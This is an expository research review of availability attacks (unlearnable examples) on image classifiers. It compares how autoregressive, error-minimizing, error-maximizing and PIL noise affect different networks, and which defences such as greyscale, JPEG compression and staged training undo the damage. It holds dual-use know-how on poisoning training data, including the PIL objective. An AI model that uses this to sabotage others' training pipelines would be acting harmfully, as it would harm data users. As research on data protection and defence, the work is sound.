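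The way they trained the victims is a better explanation. They measured separability without augmentation but trained the victims with random crops and flips. Zhu and colleagues found in 2023 that crops and flips easily destroy linear separability. The linear victims may therefore have escaped the attack because the augmented images no longer contained a shortcut they could use. Training them without augmentation would be a fairer test.

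### The same noise on different networks

The experiments with other victims are more informative, because they show that the same noise can be disastrous for one network and harmless for another. The table gives clean test accuracy on CIFAR-10 for five of the networks that Zhu, Miao and colleagues trained. The last column applies their rank correlation to each victim, using all nine attacks and the separability of the perturbed images:

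| Victim | Clean | Error-minimizing | Error-maximizing | Autoregressive | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer, fully connected | 56.15% | 32.50% | 55.78% | 56.75% | 0.72 |
| Three-layer, fully connected | 62.12% | 28.54% | 61.03% | 62.02% | 0.63 |
| LeNet-5 (small, convolutional) | 80.68% | 26.30% | 31.38% | 73.33% | 0.68 |
| ResNet-18 | 94.45% | 24.17% | 11.21% | 17.41% | 0.28 |
| ViT-B (vision transformer) | 90.92% | 27.35% | 24.21% | 24.16% | −0.05 |

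AR noise doesn't harm the two fully connected networks, but it ruins the ResNet-18 and the transformer. Linear separability predicts the damage reasonably well for the three small networks and poorly for the two large ones. Nine attacks are too few for precise correlations, but the pattern makes sense if simplicity depends on the learner.

A fully connected network has separate weights for every pixel position, so shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way would not affect how well it learns. The same is true of a linear model. AR noise consists entirely of relations between neighbouring pixels, which would no longer be adjacent after the shuffle. A convolutional filter can learn the rule once and apply it at every position, but a fully connected network would have to learn it separately at each of about 900 positions, where the photograph usually masks the noise.

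AR noise was designed for convolutional networks, but it can also work on this transformer because the transformer cuts the image into squares of 4 by 4 pixels and applies the same weights to each. Every square contains four complete 3-by-3 windows, so those weights can include the filter that cancels the noise. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues also used 4-by-4 squares, and AR noise lowered their transformer's accuracy from 84.99% to 17.13%, more than any other sample-wise noise did. The effect is weaker on CIFAR-100, where ViT-B had 24.10% accuracy and ResNet-18 only 6.19%.

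LeNet-5 fits this account less well, because it is convolutional but AR noise lowers its accuracy by only about seven points. This may be partly because its first layer usually has six filters, fewer than the ten in the classifier that Sandoval-Segura's group built by hand. Whatever the reason, "simple for a convolutional network" is too broad a description of AR noise.

The network's starting weights also seem to matter. Hapuarachchi and Xiong started from a pretrained ResNet-50, which kept 57.95% accuracy with AR noise and 76.56% with error-maximizing noise. In the 2026 study, a ResNet-50 scored 15.28% and 11.66% on the same two attacks. The studies may differ in other ways, but a network that already has good image features needs a new shortcut less.

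### Can "simple for this network" avoid circularity?

If "simple for this network" just means "whatever the network ends up relying on", the explanation can never be wrong. To be testable, it needs a measure of simplicity that doesn't depend on the damage it is supposed to predict.

One option is to check whether a network of the same kind as the victim can classify the noise alone. The hand-built classifier for AR noise can, which correctly suggests that a ResNet-18 is at risk. But the test is misleading for error-maximizing noise, because Yu's two-layer network fitted 99.9% of it, while the two-layer victim in the table lost less than half a point of accuracy. A network may be able to classify the noise alone without learning to do so when the noise is added to photographs.

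Learning speed comes closer than linear separability to explaining why the attacks work, if it is measured separately for the noise and the clean images. In 2022, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues measured how quickly a network learns the perturbed images, which mixes the two speeds.

*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) offers a network-specific measure based on the neural tangent kernel, the similarity score behind Yuan and Wu's attack. The kernel reflects how the network's output responds to changes in its weights. In the theory of very wide networks, training shrinks the error along each eigenvector of the kernel by a factor of $e^{-\eta\lambda t}$, where $\lambda$ is the eigenvalue, $\eta$ the learning rate and $t$ the training time. Labels that align with large-eigenvalue eigenvectors are therefore quick to learn. The paper calls this property "availability", a different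 meaning from the one in "availability attacks".

The paper's test used a two-layer network and handwritten digits with an added colour or patch. Availability was higher for the shortcut labels than for the true ones, as the theory predicts. However, the network also learned part of the digits' shapes, and the shortcut dominated only early in training. High availability may therefore be a better predictor of what a network learns first than of what it ends up relying on.

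In an availability attack, the noise and the image content predict the same labels, so one would have to calculate the measure separately for the noise alone and for the clean images. If AR noise is simple for a ResNet-18 but not for a fully connected network, it should score higher than the images on the ResNet-18's kernel and lower than the images on the fully connected network's kernel. The calculation doesn't require a trained victim model or its test accuracy, so it could prove the explanation wrong.

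## Does a poisoned network learn only the perturbation?

A network may not rely on a pattern even when the pattern is simple for it. To see whether poisoned networks rely on the noise, Liu and colleagues also ran the test described earlier for AR noise on seven other attacks.

### Moving the noise

One test puts noise from the training set onto other images, so a photo of a dog might carry the noise of a truck, and counts "truck" as the correct answer. A network that always follows the noise scores 100%. A network that recognizes every photo and ignores the noise scores only 10%, because the photo and the noise belong to the same class in one random pair in ten. A network that guesses at random also scores 10%.

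| Noise | Surrogate | Linear fit to the noise alone | Predictions that follow the moved noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | None | 39.58% | 99.5% |
| Perturbation-induced linearization | Linear model | | 97% |
| LSP | None | 100% | 94% |
| Neural tangent | Formula for very wide networks | 100% | 89% |
| Error-minimizing | Network trained along with the noise | 100% | 44% |
| Self-ensemble protection | Saved copies from a training run | | 27% |
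| Robust error-minimizing | Adversarially trained network | 100% | 18% |
| Error-maximizing, targeted | Fully trained network | 100% | 17% |

(Perturbation-induced linearization is Liu's own attack. The linear fits are the 2023 measurements by Sandoval-Segura and colleagues.)

For the first four attacks, the network classifies photos by the noise even when the noise conflicts with the image content. Whether it has seen the photo before makes little difference. With neural tangent noise, the score is 88.96% on training photos and 88.49% on test photos.

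Robust error-minimizing noise gives a very different result. If the network gets every matching pair right, those pairs account for 10 of its 18 percentage points. The other 8 come from the 90% of pairs in which photo and noise disagree, so the network follows the noise in about 9% of those, which is no better than guessing. But the network doesn't recognize the photos either, since it labels only 20.02% of the clean training images correctly without noise.

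Fowl's error-maximizing noise produced a similar puzzle. The network failed on its own training images once their noise was removed, so it plainly needs the noise. Yet the targeted version of that noise loses nearly all its influence on a different photo. These networks probably respond to the combination of the noise and its own image. A small change can push one photo across a network's decision boundary and do nothing to another. If so, the noise still supplies a shortcut, but the network can't use it independently of the image.

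The attacks may differ because of their surrogates. Networks follow the moved noise most reliably when the attacker used no surrogate or a very simple one, and least reliably when the surrogate was well trained. This fits the account by Zhang, Yu and colleagues, in which noise depends less on the label, and so more on the image, once the surrogate is trained. Error-minimizing noise is in between, and it lost only part of its strength when Ren and colleagues shuffled it within each class.

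How well a linear model fits the noise alone doesn't predict whether networks will follow that noise, since they follow AR noise but not error-maximizing noise, which is perfectly separable. This seems to depend on whether a network can still recognize the noise on a photo that the attacker didn't compute it for.

### Removing a suspected shortcut

If a victim processes the images to remove one component and the network then learns normally, the shortcut must have depended on that component. If the network still fails to learn normally, the result is harder to interpret, because the noise may contain a second shortcut or the processing may have missed the first. The effect of the processing on clean images also matters, because it limits the accuracy one can expect.

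One test of this kind is the orthogonal projection that Sandoval-Segura and colleagues used, which removes the directions a linear model relies on. It undoes nearly all the harm from LSP but none of the harm from AR noise, although Zhu, Miao and colleagues dispute the AR result. Pictures of the linear model's weights help explain the difference. The weights learned from AR images look like those learned from clean images, so the projection removes some image content and leaves the noise.

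The same test gives different results for the two versions of error-minimizing noise. Accuracy rises from 14.49% to 89.98% with class-wise noise, but reaches only 65.17% with sample-wise noise. Accuracy also recovers with one-pixel images, from 15.35% to 87.94%, and the linear model's weights show which pixel was altered.

On CIFAR-100, projection removes a hundred directions and harms training on clean images more than on perturbed ones. A network trained on projected clean images scores only 26.78%, down from 74.14% without projection, while one trained on projected images with class-wise random noise scores 51.23%. Presumably the linear model fits the noise when it is present, so the projection removes less of the image content. Projection is a poor way to repair CIFAR-100, but the higher score with noise shows that even a linear model relies more on the noise than on the image content.

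The simpler method of averaging the images of a class and subtracting the result turns out not to work. When Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tried it, accuracy was still only 13.05% with LSP and 12.62% with one-pixel noise. They point out that a victim can't do the same to test images, whose class is unknown. A line of algebra shows how bad this is. If $\bar{x}_y$ is the average clean image of class $y$ and $\delta_y$ is its noise, then

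$$(x + \delta_y) - (\bar{x}_y + \delta_y) = x - \bar{x}_y$$

The noise is gone, but every image of the class now contains the same new pattern, $-\bar{x}_y$, which is another class-wise shortcut. Projection avoids this because it treats every image the same way, whatever its class.

### Colour and fine detail

Greyscale conversion tests whether a shortcut depends on colour. JPEG compression tests whether it depends on fine detail, more of which is lost at lower quality settings. These are clean test accuracies that Liu and colleagues measured for a ResNet-18:

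| Training data | Crops and flips only | Greyscale | JPEG 90 | JPEG 50 | JPEG 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 91.45% | 88.84% | 90.99% | 87.87% | 83.90% |
| Error-minimizing | 24.82% | 89.15% | 25.75% | 55.12% | 80.94% |
| LSP | 23.92% | 82.79% | 26.17% | 34.72% | 79.34% |
| Neural tangent | 30.22% | 70.55% | 41.57% | 63.48% | 74.64% |
| Robust error-minimizing | 23.24% | 69.35% | 67.21% | 82.85% | 82.79% |
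| Error-maximizing, targeted | 19.11% | 19.38% | 20.10% | 78.69% | 83.14% |
| Autoregressive | 17.57% | 38.38% | 53.53% | 86.53% | 83.35% |

Converting the images to greyscale removes all the harm from error-minimizing noise. The network does as well as it would on clean greyscale images, so this shortcut depends on colour. The conversion does not change the harm from targeted error-maximizing noise, so that shortcut must survive in the brightness of the image.

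Under JPEG compression, AR noise has lost nearly all its effect by quality 50, whereas LSP noise still works at that setting and fails only at quality 10. We can roughly predict this from how JPEG works. It splits an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, writes each block as a sum of 64 cosine patterns and rounds the 64 coefficients. LSP noise is made of squares of the same size. If the two grids line up, all the noise in a square goes into the coefficient for the block's average. With an $\ell_2$ budget of 1, the noise typically shifts that coefficient by about 25, after JPEG has separated brightness from colour. The usual rounding step for the coefficient is 16 at quality 50 and 80 at quality 10, so the noise survives fairly well at quality 50 but is largely lost at quality 10.

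AR noise has the same total strength but varies from pixel to pixel. If it were spread evenly over the 64 coefficients, each would shift by about 3. The smallest rounding step at quality 50 is 10, and the steps for fine detail are several times larger, so most of the shifts would disappear in the rounding. Real AR noise is not spread perfectly evenly, but the estimate shows how compression can affect two kinds of noise with the same norm so differently.

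*Image Shortcut Squeezing*, by a different group (Liu and colleagues), traces these differences to the surrogate. Surrogates at an early stage of training tend to produce noise that varies slowly across the image, which can be countered by converting images to greyscale. Well-trained surrogates tend to produce fine-grained noise, which JPEG compression counters. The surrogate's training seems to affect both where the shortcut lies in the image and whether it works on other images.

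*Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization* (2026) introduces FUSE, an attack whose shortcut is not tied to a particular frequency band and is also meant to work after low-pass filtering, which removes fine detail. A filter's success against one kind of noise therefore doesn't show that networks have a general weakness for colour or texture.

### What the last layer hides

A network can have low accuracy on clean images and still have learned something about them. In a ResNet-18, all the layers before the last one turn an image into 512 numbers, called its features, and the last layer combines these into one score per class. The features could contain a lot of information about dogs and trucks while the last layer uses it wrongly or not at all.

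Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tested this with deep feature reweighting, a method from research on misleading correlations in training data. They trained a ResNet-18 on perturbed images for 60 epochs and saved its weights after each one. For each saved copy, they froze the features, fitted a new last layer on 5,000 clean training images and measured the accuracy on clean test images. As a control, they did the same to a network with random weights, which had never been trained. The last column gives the best result over all the epochs:

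| Training data | Original last layer, end of training | New last layer, best epoch |
|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | | 35.97% |
| Error-maximizing, targeted | 7.96% | 69.99% |
| Random, class-wise | 10.03% | 66.79% |
| Autoregressive | 13.77% | 58.73% |
| Neural tangent | 40.78% | 57.12% |
| Four blocks, class-wise | 10.32% | 48.09% |
| One pixel | 15.35% | 47.70% |
| LSP | 25.75% | 43.31% |
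| Robust error-minimizing | 26.86% | 41.02% |
| Error-minimizing, sample-wise | 24.56% | 39.56% |
| Error-minimizing, class-wise | 14.49% | 34.09% |

Random features already give 35.97% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing, so a result of 40% is little evidence of learning. The network trained on error-minimizing noise scores less than four points above the random one, and the comparison favours it because its score is the best of 60 attempts. In the paper's charts, the random network scores about 40%, which would leave no gain. It's fair to say that a ResNet-18 trained on error-minimizing noise ends up with almost no useful features beyond those it could have had by chance.

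At the other extreme, a network trained on images with error-maximizing noise labels fewer than 8% of clean images correctly by the end of training, but reaches nearly 70% with a new last layer. Its features improve throughout training while its own accuracy falls. The researchers' explanation is that adversarial noise contains features that networks use to classify images, so a network that learns the noise also learns something about the photos.

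If an attacker perturbs every dog image so that a surrogate model classifies it as a cat, but keeps the label "dog", the victim network learns to associate cat features with that label. It then classifies clean cat images as dogs. Its accuracy falls below chance because it has learned real features but maps them to the wrong labels, and training a new last layer can correct this mapping. Liu and colleagues mention that a network poisoned by self-ensemble protection maps one class to another in this way.

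This suggests another reason why the swap test failed for such noise. If the network relies on the photo and mislabels it, adding noise from another image won't change its answer much. Checking which wrong label the network gives each clean class, with and without the moved noise, would help distinguish this explanation from the combination account.

The result for AR noise depends more on the network. With a new last layer, a vision transformer trained on AR images reached 60.53% accuracy, compared with 37.40% for random weights. But VGG-16 gained only 1.29 points over random weights, and GoogLeNet scored 7.96 points below them. With error-maximizing noise, all four networks gained at least 23 points.

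With AR noise and class-wise random noise, the useful features also appear only in the first epochs, before the synthetic patterns corrupt them. For these two, deep feature reweighting mostly confirms that the early network was good. The network's own last layer could already use those features, since the peaks Zhu and colleagues measured without any retraining are higher than the figures in the table. The test is most informative for error-maximizing and neural tangent noise, where useful features keep accumulating.

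### What 5,000 clean images are worth

Deep feature reweighting needs 5,000 clean images, a tenth of CIFAR-10. Someone with those images could instead train a new network on them. In their first AR paper, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues had already trained a ResNet-18 on a randomly chosen clean tenth of the training set, and it scored 81.01%. That is eleven points higher than the best result in the table and more than twenty points higher than the result for AR noise.

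This undermines the practical conclusion of the 2023 paper, which warns that protection is not assured because someone could extract useful features from data that its owner thought was protected. In these experiments, most of the accuracy comes from the clean images, and the frozen features limit it. Someone with 5,000 clean images would have no reason to use the poisoned network in this way.

The claim that networks learn something about the images still holds, at least for some kinds of noise. The random network had the same 5,000 images and the same new last layer, but it did 34 points worse than the network trained on error-maximizing noise, so the difference must come from the perturbed data. To find out whether this is useful to a victim, one would have to unfreeze the poisoned network and train all its layers on the same 5,000 images. If its accuracy ended above 81.01%, it would have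 learned something from the perturbed data that the clean images couldn't supply by themselves.

### Image features come first

When a poisoned network learns about the images, it often does so at the start of training. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Unlearnable Examples Give a False Sense of Data Privacy*, tracked a ResNet-18 trained on perturbed CIFAR-10. Its accuracy rose on both the perturbed training images and the clean test images for the first three epochs. Then training accuracy rose sharply while test accuracy dropped sharply. They saw the same pattern with two larger networks and on CIFAR-100.

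The length of the first phase depends on the type of noise. In Liu's comparison of weight updates, training on AR images resembled training on clean images for four epochs, but training on LSP images differed from clean training within the first epoch.

Even a linear model can show this detour. In *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?*, Ye, Su and Qian (2025) trained a single layer with 12 inputs and 10 outputs on artificial data, to which they added a version of the one-pixel shortcut. Their plot shows the weights moving first towards the best solution for clean data and then away from it. The plot includes only the two directions in which the weights moved most, so it illustrates the detour but doesn't measure it. Still, it suggests that the two phases don't require a deep network.

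Dang and colleagues think that in deep networks the problem starts in the shallow layers, the ones nearest the image. To test this, they trained a ResNet-18 on clean CIFAR-10 to 92.41% accuracy. They copied its first two residual blocks (groups of layers) into one new network with random weights and its last two into another. They then froze the copied blocks and trained the rest of each network on perturbed images. The network with clean shallow blocks did better on clean test images.

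Their explanation is that shallow layers that have learned to detect the noise pass it on, leaving deeper layers with little else to use. The experiment supports this, but the two transplants are not equally fair tests. Clean shallow layers provide edges and textures that any later layer can build on, but clean deep layers were trained on inputs that the new shallow layers don't yet produce. This mismatch would be a disadvantage even without noise, and running both transplants on clean data would show how large it is.

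Two later studies that start from pretrained networks point to the same layers. In *When Priors Backfire* (2026), freezing either the first or the second layer group of a ResNet-18 raised clean accuracy for several attacks. *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (2026) compares the features of a clean image with those of its perturbed copy at each depth. In a network trained from scratch, the features become less similar from layer to layer as the network amplifies the noise. With frozen pretrained shallow layers, they stay similar throughout. A perturbation of 8/255 is small compared with a photo, so a network has to amplify it before it can dominate the prediction. These results suggest that the amplification begins in the early layers.

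### Holding the network in the first phase

If image features come first, a victim might keep them by stopping the shallow layers from changing any further. The staged training that Dang and colleagues propose does roughly this, and it doubles as a test of their account. After every epoch, they check how tightly the network's features cluster by class, because features based on the noise form tighter and better separated clusters than features based on photos. With $k$ classes, their measure is

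$$\mathrm{ACM} = \frac{1}{k(k-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} \frac{d_{ij}}{r_i s_i + r_j s_j}$$

Here $d_{ij}$ is the smallest distance between an image of class $i$ and one of class $j$, $s_i$ is the average distance of class $i$'s images from the class centre, and $r_i$ is the largest such distance. They calculate the distances on a two-dimensional map of the features. When the measure exceeds a threshold, they restore the weights from the previous epoch and continue training with much lower learning rates in the shallow layers.

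With ordinary training, a ResNet-18 reached 21.86% accuracy when its training data was poisoned with robust error-minimizing noise. Staged training raised this to 82.11%, and to 82.48% with error-maximizing noise and 82.11% with AR noise. The same method gives 82.43% on clean data, so the noise has almost no effect on its accuracy. The method itself lowers accuracy on clean data by ten points. The poisoned training sets contained no clean images, although the researchers say that about 20 clean images help in choosing the threshold.

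This is stronger evidence than deep feature reweighting that a network can still learn useful features from the perturbed images. It also changes how to read the earlier table, where a ResNet-18 trained normally on robust error-minimizing noise had features that gave only 41.02% accuracy. A network trained differently on the same kind of noise reached 82.11%. Poor features after ordinary training are therefore a result of that training and don't show how much useful information the data contain.

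The method works less well with LSP (42.73%), one-pixel noise (53.25%) and ordinary error-minimizing noise (58.63%). For LSP, this may be because there is hardly any first phase to preserve. Results also vary between networks. A wide ResNet reached only 39.84% on the robust noise, and a DenseNet reached only 59.02% even on clean data, so the near-perfect recovery on ResNet-18 is not typical.

Dang and colleagues also tried switching back to ordinary training after the alarm. Each time, the network went back to learning the noise, although it already had useful image features. Wu and colleagues saw something similar when they continued training a good network on one-pixel images. Learning image features first therefore doesn't protect them. After a few epochs, the network still gets many training images wrong, and detecting the noise corrects nearly all of those errors at once, so training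 still favors learning it. Once the network has learned the noise, the loss is close to zero and little is left to preserve the older features. Consistent with this last step, Dang and colleagues found that the gradients in a shallow layer soon became very small.

Whether training then destroys the older features depends on the noise. With AR noise and class-wise random noise, a new last layer does worse on copies of the network saved later in training than on early ones, so training has destroyed useful features. With error-maximizing noise, the later features are better, but the original last layer maps them to the wrong classes. Networks of both kinds score near or below chance on clean images, so test accuracy alone doesn't distinguish them.

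### A task the noise does not predict

Training doesn't lead a network to rely on noise that doesn't help with the task. Ye and colleagues added error-minimizing, one-pixel and AR noise to images from Taskonomy, a collection of indoor scenes with several kinds of labels. They trained one network on four tasks together: classifying the scene, finding key points, estimating depth and dividing the image into segments. The noise did little harm, and the network still learned tasks such as segmentation well.

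They attribute this partly to conflicts between the tasks, which make it hard for one perturbation to serve as a shortcut for all of them. A more basic obstacle is that noise encoding "kitchen" contains no information about how far away the table is, so the network has to use the photo to estimate depth. Because the four tasks share most of their layers, the features it learns for depth are also available for classifying the scene.

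## What other explanations have been proposed?

Ye and colleagues call linear separability the predominant explanation of availability attacks, but researchers have proposed others. The oldest of these is that error-maximizing noise contains real features of the wrong class. Of two papers from 2026, one argues that the noise makes a deep network behave like a linear model, and the other that it makes the network's features of clean and perturbed images share less. The first explanation competes with the idea that the noise is an arbitrary planted pattern, but only for some attacks. The other two probably describe what a shortcut does to a network.

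### Real features with the wrong label

An adversarial perturbation looks like static to a person. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that a network finds genuine information in it. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

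$$\mathbb{E}\left[y \cdot f(x)\right] \geq \rho \quad \text{for some } \rho > 0$$

It is robustly useful if it still agrees after an attacker has picked the worst perturbation within the budget $\Delta$:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta} \, y \cdot f(x+\delta)\right] \geq \gamma \quad \text{for some } \gamma > 0$$

A non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. Suppose photos of cats were on average 1/255 brighter than photos of dogs at a scattered set of pixels. A sum over those pixels would help tell cats from dogs, so it is useful. An attacker who may change each value by 8/255 can easily reverse the difference, so it isn't robust.

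To find out whether networks use such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which only the non-robust features of each image match its label. They picked a target class for each image, either at random or by a fixed rule that maps each class to another. They then perturbed the image slightly until a trained network assigned it to the target class, and labelled it as that class. A person would see, for example, a photograph of a dog labelled "cat". A new network trained on these images still classified ordinary photographs well. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues repeated both versions of the experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) and also found that the networks generalized.

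The version with the fixed rule is more striking. If every dog is labeled "cat", a network can fit the data by learning what dogs look like and calling them cats, but it would then call clean dogs cats too. The networks still classified clean photos correctly at a rate well above chance, so they must often have relied more on the faint cat features than on the visible dog.

Fowl and colleagues used the same kind of image but kept the original label. Dogs with cat features are labeled "dog" in Fowl's class-targeted dataset and "cat" in Ilyas's. When the attacker pairs classes by a fixed rule, the two datasets differ only in the names of the ten labels, so renaming the outputs of a network trained on one gives a network trained on the other. Fowl's victim network therefore classifies a clean cat as a dog whenever Ilyas's network classifies it correctly. Fowl's confusion charts show this pattern,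 with victim networks mixing up the classes that the attacker had paired.

### Why accuracy can fall below chance

Error-maximizing noise lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 6.25%. If the noise were meaningless, the victim should have scored about 10%. A network that has learned only a meaningless pattern finds no pattern in a clean image, so its answer is unrelated to the true class. Let $q_k$ be the share of test images to which it gives label $k$. Each of the ten classes makes up a tenth of the test set, so its expected accuracy is

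$$\sum_{k=1}^{10} q_k \times \tfrac{1}{10} = 10\%$$

A network that ignores the images should score about 10%, even if it labels every image a truck. With 10,000 test images, luck rarely changes the result by as much as one percentage point. To score 6.25%, a network has to detect something about the true class and tend to predict a different one.

Three other networks scored between 6.11% and 7.16%. VGG-19 scored 10.98% with the untargeted attack but 7.03% with the class-targeted one. By contrast, accuracy on CIFAR-10 mostly stayed at or above 10% with LSP, coloured blocks and AR noise, whose recipes never use the photographs. (Scores below 10% on the house numbers mean less, because some digits are much more common there than others.)

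Fowl and colleagues also relabelled the untargeted images, giving each one the wrong class that the surrogate predicted for it. A ResNet-18 trained on the same pixels with the new labels reached 75.69% accuracy on clean images, compared with 6.25% with the original labels. A victim can't repair the data this way, because choosing the labels requires the attacker's surrogate.

The improvement could also have come from the surrogate's labels alone. A network can sometimes learn from another network's predictions even on unrelated pictures, because the predictions reveal where the other network's decision boundaries lie. To test this, Fowl and colleagues labelled pictures of house numbers with the CIFAR-10 surrogate's predictions and trained a network on these labelled pictures. It did not reach comparable accuracy on CIFAR-10, so the perturbed photos seem to contain information that the surrogate's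 labels do not supply.

In Fowl and colleagues' ImageNet results, real features of another class did the most damage when they also predicted the training label, as any shortcut must. A ResNet-18 scored 66.56% after clean training, 36.63% with the untargeted attack and 1.45% with the class-targeted one, which lowered accuracy to 3.57% even with half the budget. Fowl and colleagues suggest that untargeted noise pushes images into a small number of the thousand classes. If dogs, wolves and foxes all receive cat features, those features don't help a network tell the three labels apart, so it is less likely to learn them. The class-targeted attack gives each class a different set of borrowed features.

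### Do all adversarial examples contain such features?

Independently trained networks tend to learn similar non-robust features, which is how Ilyas and colleagues explain why adversarial examples made for one network often fool another. If these features also do the damage in training, noise that fools more networks should make better training noise. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues measured both effects. The second column gives the average share of images that four networks trained on clean data misclassified, and the third gives the final accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained on the images:

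| Attack | Fools other networks | Clean test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 17.34% | 61.84% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 80.26% | 11.59% |
| PGD, 250 steps | 91.70% | 8.15% |
| PGD with momentum, 10 steps | 33.63% | 25.27% |
| PGD with momentum, 100 steps | 41.46% | 14.58% |
| PGD with momentum, 250 steps | 38.12% | 12.36% |
| Recolouring, warping and noise, 100 steps | 91.13% | 80.00% |

The first three rows fit the prediction, but the recoloured images mentioned earlier do not. The 250-step momentum attack doesn't fit either, because it fools other networks less than half as often as the 100-step PGD attack but does almost the same damage.

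This objection is weaker than it looks, because the second column counts any wrong answer. A network may misclassify a recoloured and warped dog because the image has lost dog features, without gaining those of any particular other class. Relabelling the recoloured images with the classes the surrogate predicts for them would separate the two cases. If the images contain features of those classes, a network trained with the new labels should do well on clean photos.

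Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that some adversarial examples contain no useful features. Crawford and colleagues call these adversarial bugs, meaning blind spots of one particular network. To identify such bugs, they train four more networks of the same kind from different starting weights and compare the group's average prediction for an image before and after the perturbation. If the prediction hardly changes, the perturbation exploits a bug.

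Adversarial examples that exploit bugs in a single network are fragile. Crawford and colleagues applied random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes to ordinary adversarial examples, and the attacked network still classified 95.1% of them as the target class. When they made examples that would not fool the other networks, it classified only 3.9% as the target class after the same changes, and 85.7% as their true class. A network trained on such examples with their target labels did not learn to classify clean images.

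The non-robust-feature account can therefore be tested. If it is right, perturbations made of bugs should do little damage under the original labels, even if they fool the surrogate every time, and should not push accuracy below chance. Crawford and colleagues also found that bugs are common when the budget is small, while larger budgets mostly change real features. This fits Fowl's results at a budget of 4/255, where a ResNet-18 kept 40.14% accuracy under the untargeted attack, but a smaller budget would weaken any kind of noise.

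Borrowed features can't explain every availability attack. LSP and AR noise contain no features of real objects such as cats. Error-minimizing noise also fits the account badly, because it pushes a picture of a dog towards the label "dog". If it added real dog features, the victim should learn something true about dogs, yet networks trained on it learn almost no useful features. There is good evidence, however, that error-maximizing noise adds features from other classes. The noise is still a shortcut, but under this account it is wrong to assume that a poisoned network has learned nothing about the images.

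### An attack made with a linear model

If networks like patterns that a linear model can read, an attacker may not need a deep surrogate at all. Liu and colleagues built perturbation-induced linearization (PIL) on this idea. Their surrogate is a linear classifier $f(x) = xw$ without a constant term. They train it on the clean images, freeze its weights and then adjust each perturbation in 30 steps to minimize

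$$\lambda \, L_{\mathrm{CE}}\big(f(\delta),\, y\big) + (1-\lambda)\, L_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(x-\delta),\, u\big)$$

The first term is the usual classification loss, applied to the perturbation alone, so it is small when the surrogate can predict the label $y$ from the noise. In the second term, $L_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the surrogate's prediction for the altered image is from $u$, which gives every class the same probability. This term is small when the surrogate can't classify the altered image. Liu and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.9, which puts most of the weight on the first term.

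PIL subtracts the perturbation instead of adding it. For a linear surrogate, $f(x-\delta) = f(x) - f(\delta)$, so subtracting a pattern that looks like "dog" lowers the score for "dog". The altered dog photo then contains evidence against its label, which the victim model learns to treat as a sign of a dog. PIL is therefore close to error-maximizing noise made with a linear surrogate. The main difference is that the noise changes a linear model's scores by the same amount on every image. This may be why victim models follow PIL noise when it is moved to another photo, but don't follow noise from a well-trained deep surrogate.

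These are the results for a ResNet-18:

| Dataset | Clean training | PIL |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 95.64% | 15.94% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.11% | 12.77% |
| CIFAR-100 | 72.70% | 2.11% |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 66.00% | 2.26% |

On CIFAR-10, four other networks had accuracies between 14.05% and 20.32%. Generating the noise took 40.53 seconds, compared with about 27 minutes for error-minimizing noise and 15 hours for its robust variant. PIL also works on greyscale images, where accuracy is 17.01%. JPEG compression at medium quality raises accuracy to 50.87%, and adversarial training at 8/255 raises it to 79.25%, close to the 80.59% the same training achieves on clean data.

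Nearly all the damage comes from the label term, which gives the network a pattern that predicts the label. A ResNet-18 scored 13.12% when the attack used only this term, and 90.71% when it used only the obfuscation term, which hides the image content from a linear model. The obfuscation term is therefore nearly harmless by itself, but adding it to the label term makes the attack a little more reliable. Over six choices of augmentation, accuracy averages 14.8% with both terms and 16.5% with the label term alone.

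Judging by the formula, this pattern is also probably close to class-wise noise. The photograph $x$ appears only in the second term. Without that term, the perturbations of a class differ only in their random starting values, so they should look much alike after 30 steps towards the same goal. PIL therefore supports the shortcut account well, regardless of its effect on the victim model's linearity.

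### Does the noise make networks linear?

Liu and colleagues propose that availability attacks in general work by making deep networks more linear. They argue that a network that behaves like a linear model has less capacity and can't learn complex features of the images.

Their test uses the fast gradient sign method, an attack on a trained network that takes a single step. It moves every pixel value by $\epsilon$ in whichever direction increases the loss. If the loss is approximately linear near the image, the step raises it by about

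$$\epsilon \, \lVert \nabla_x \mathcal{L} \rVert_1$$

where the second factor adds up the sizes of the loss's slopes in all pixel values. Liu and colleagues take a large drop in accuracy as a sign of a linear network.

A fully poisoned network has almost no accuracy left to lose, so they perturbed only half of the training images. As a control, they trained networks on the same amount of clean data without the perturbed half. The table gives the additional percentage points of accuracy that the half-poisoned networks lost at each step size:

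| Noise | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-maximizing, targeted | 25.44 | 24.51 | 13.24 | 1.38 |
| Autoregressive | 25.15 | 18.39 | 7.12 | 3.04 |
| Neural tangent | 17.50 | 21.10 | 16.00 | 10.50 |
| Robust error-minimizing | 17.48 | 21.15 | 21.92 | 18.76 |
| PIL | 16.40 | 18.14 | 14.22 | 9.80 |
| LSP | 14.26 | 16.27 | 12.20 | 7.67 |
| Error-minimizing | 13.37 | 13.95 | 9.08 | 4.65 |
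| Self-ensemble protection | 9.60 | 11.48 | 7.94 | 1.20 |

The effect at 1/255 is probably real for all eight attacks. The seven separately trained controls lost between 23.1 and 29.2 points at that step size, so chance could explain a difference of a few points but is unlikely to explain one of ten or more. At 8/255 the controls differ by nine points, so the smaller numbers in the last column are weak evidence of an effect. The effect is also less consistent when only a small share of the images is perturbed. With self-ensemble protection on 10% of the images, the network lost eight points fewer than its control.

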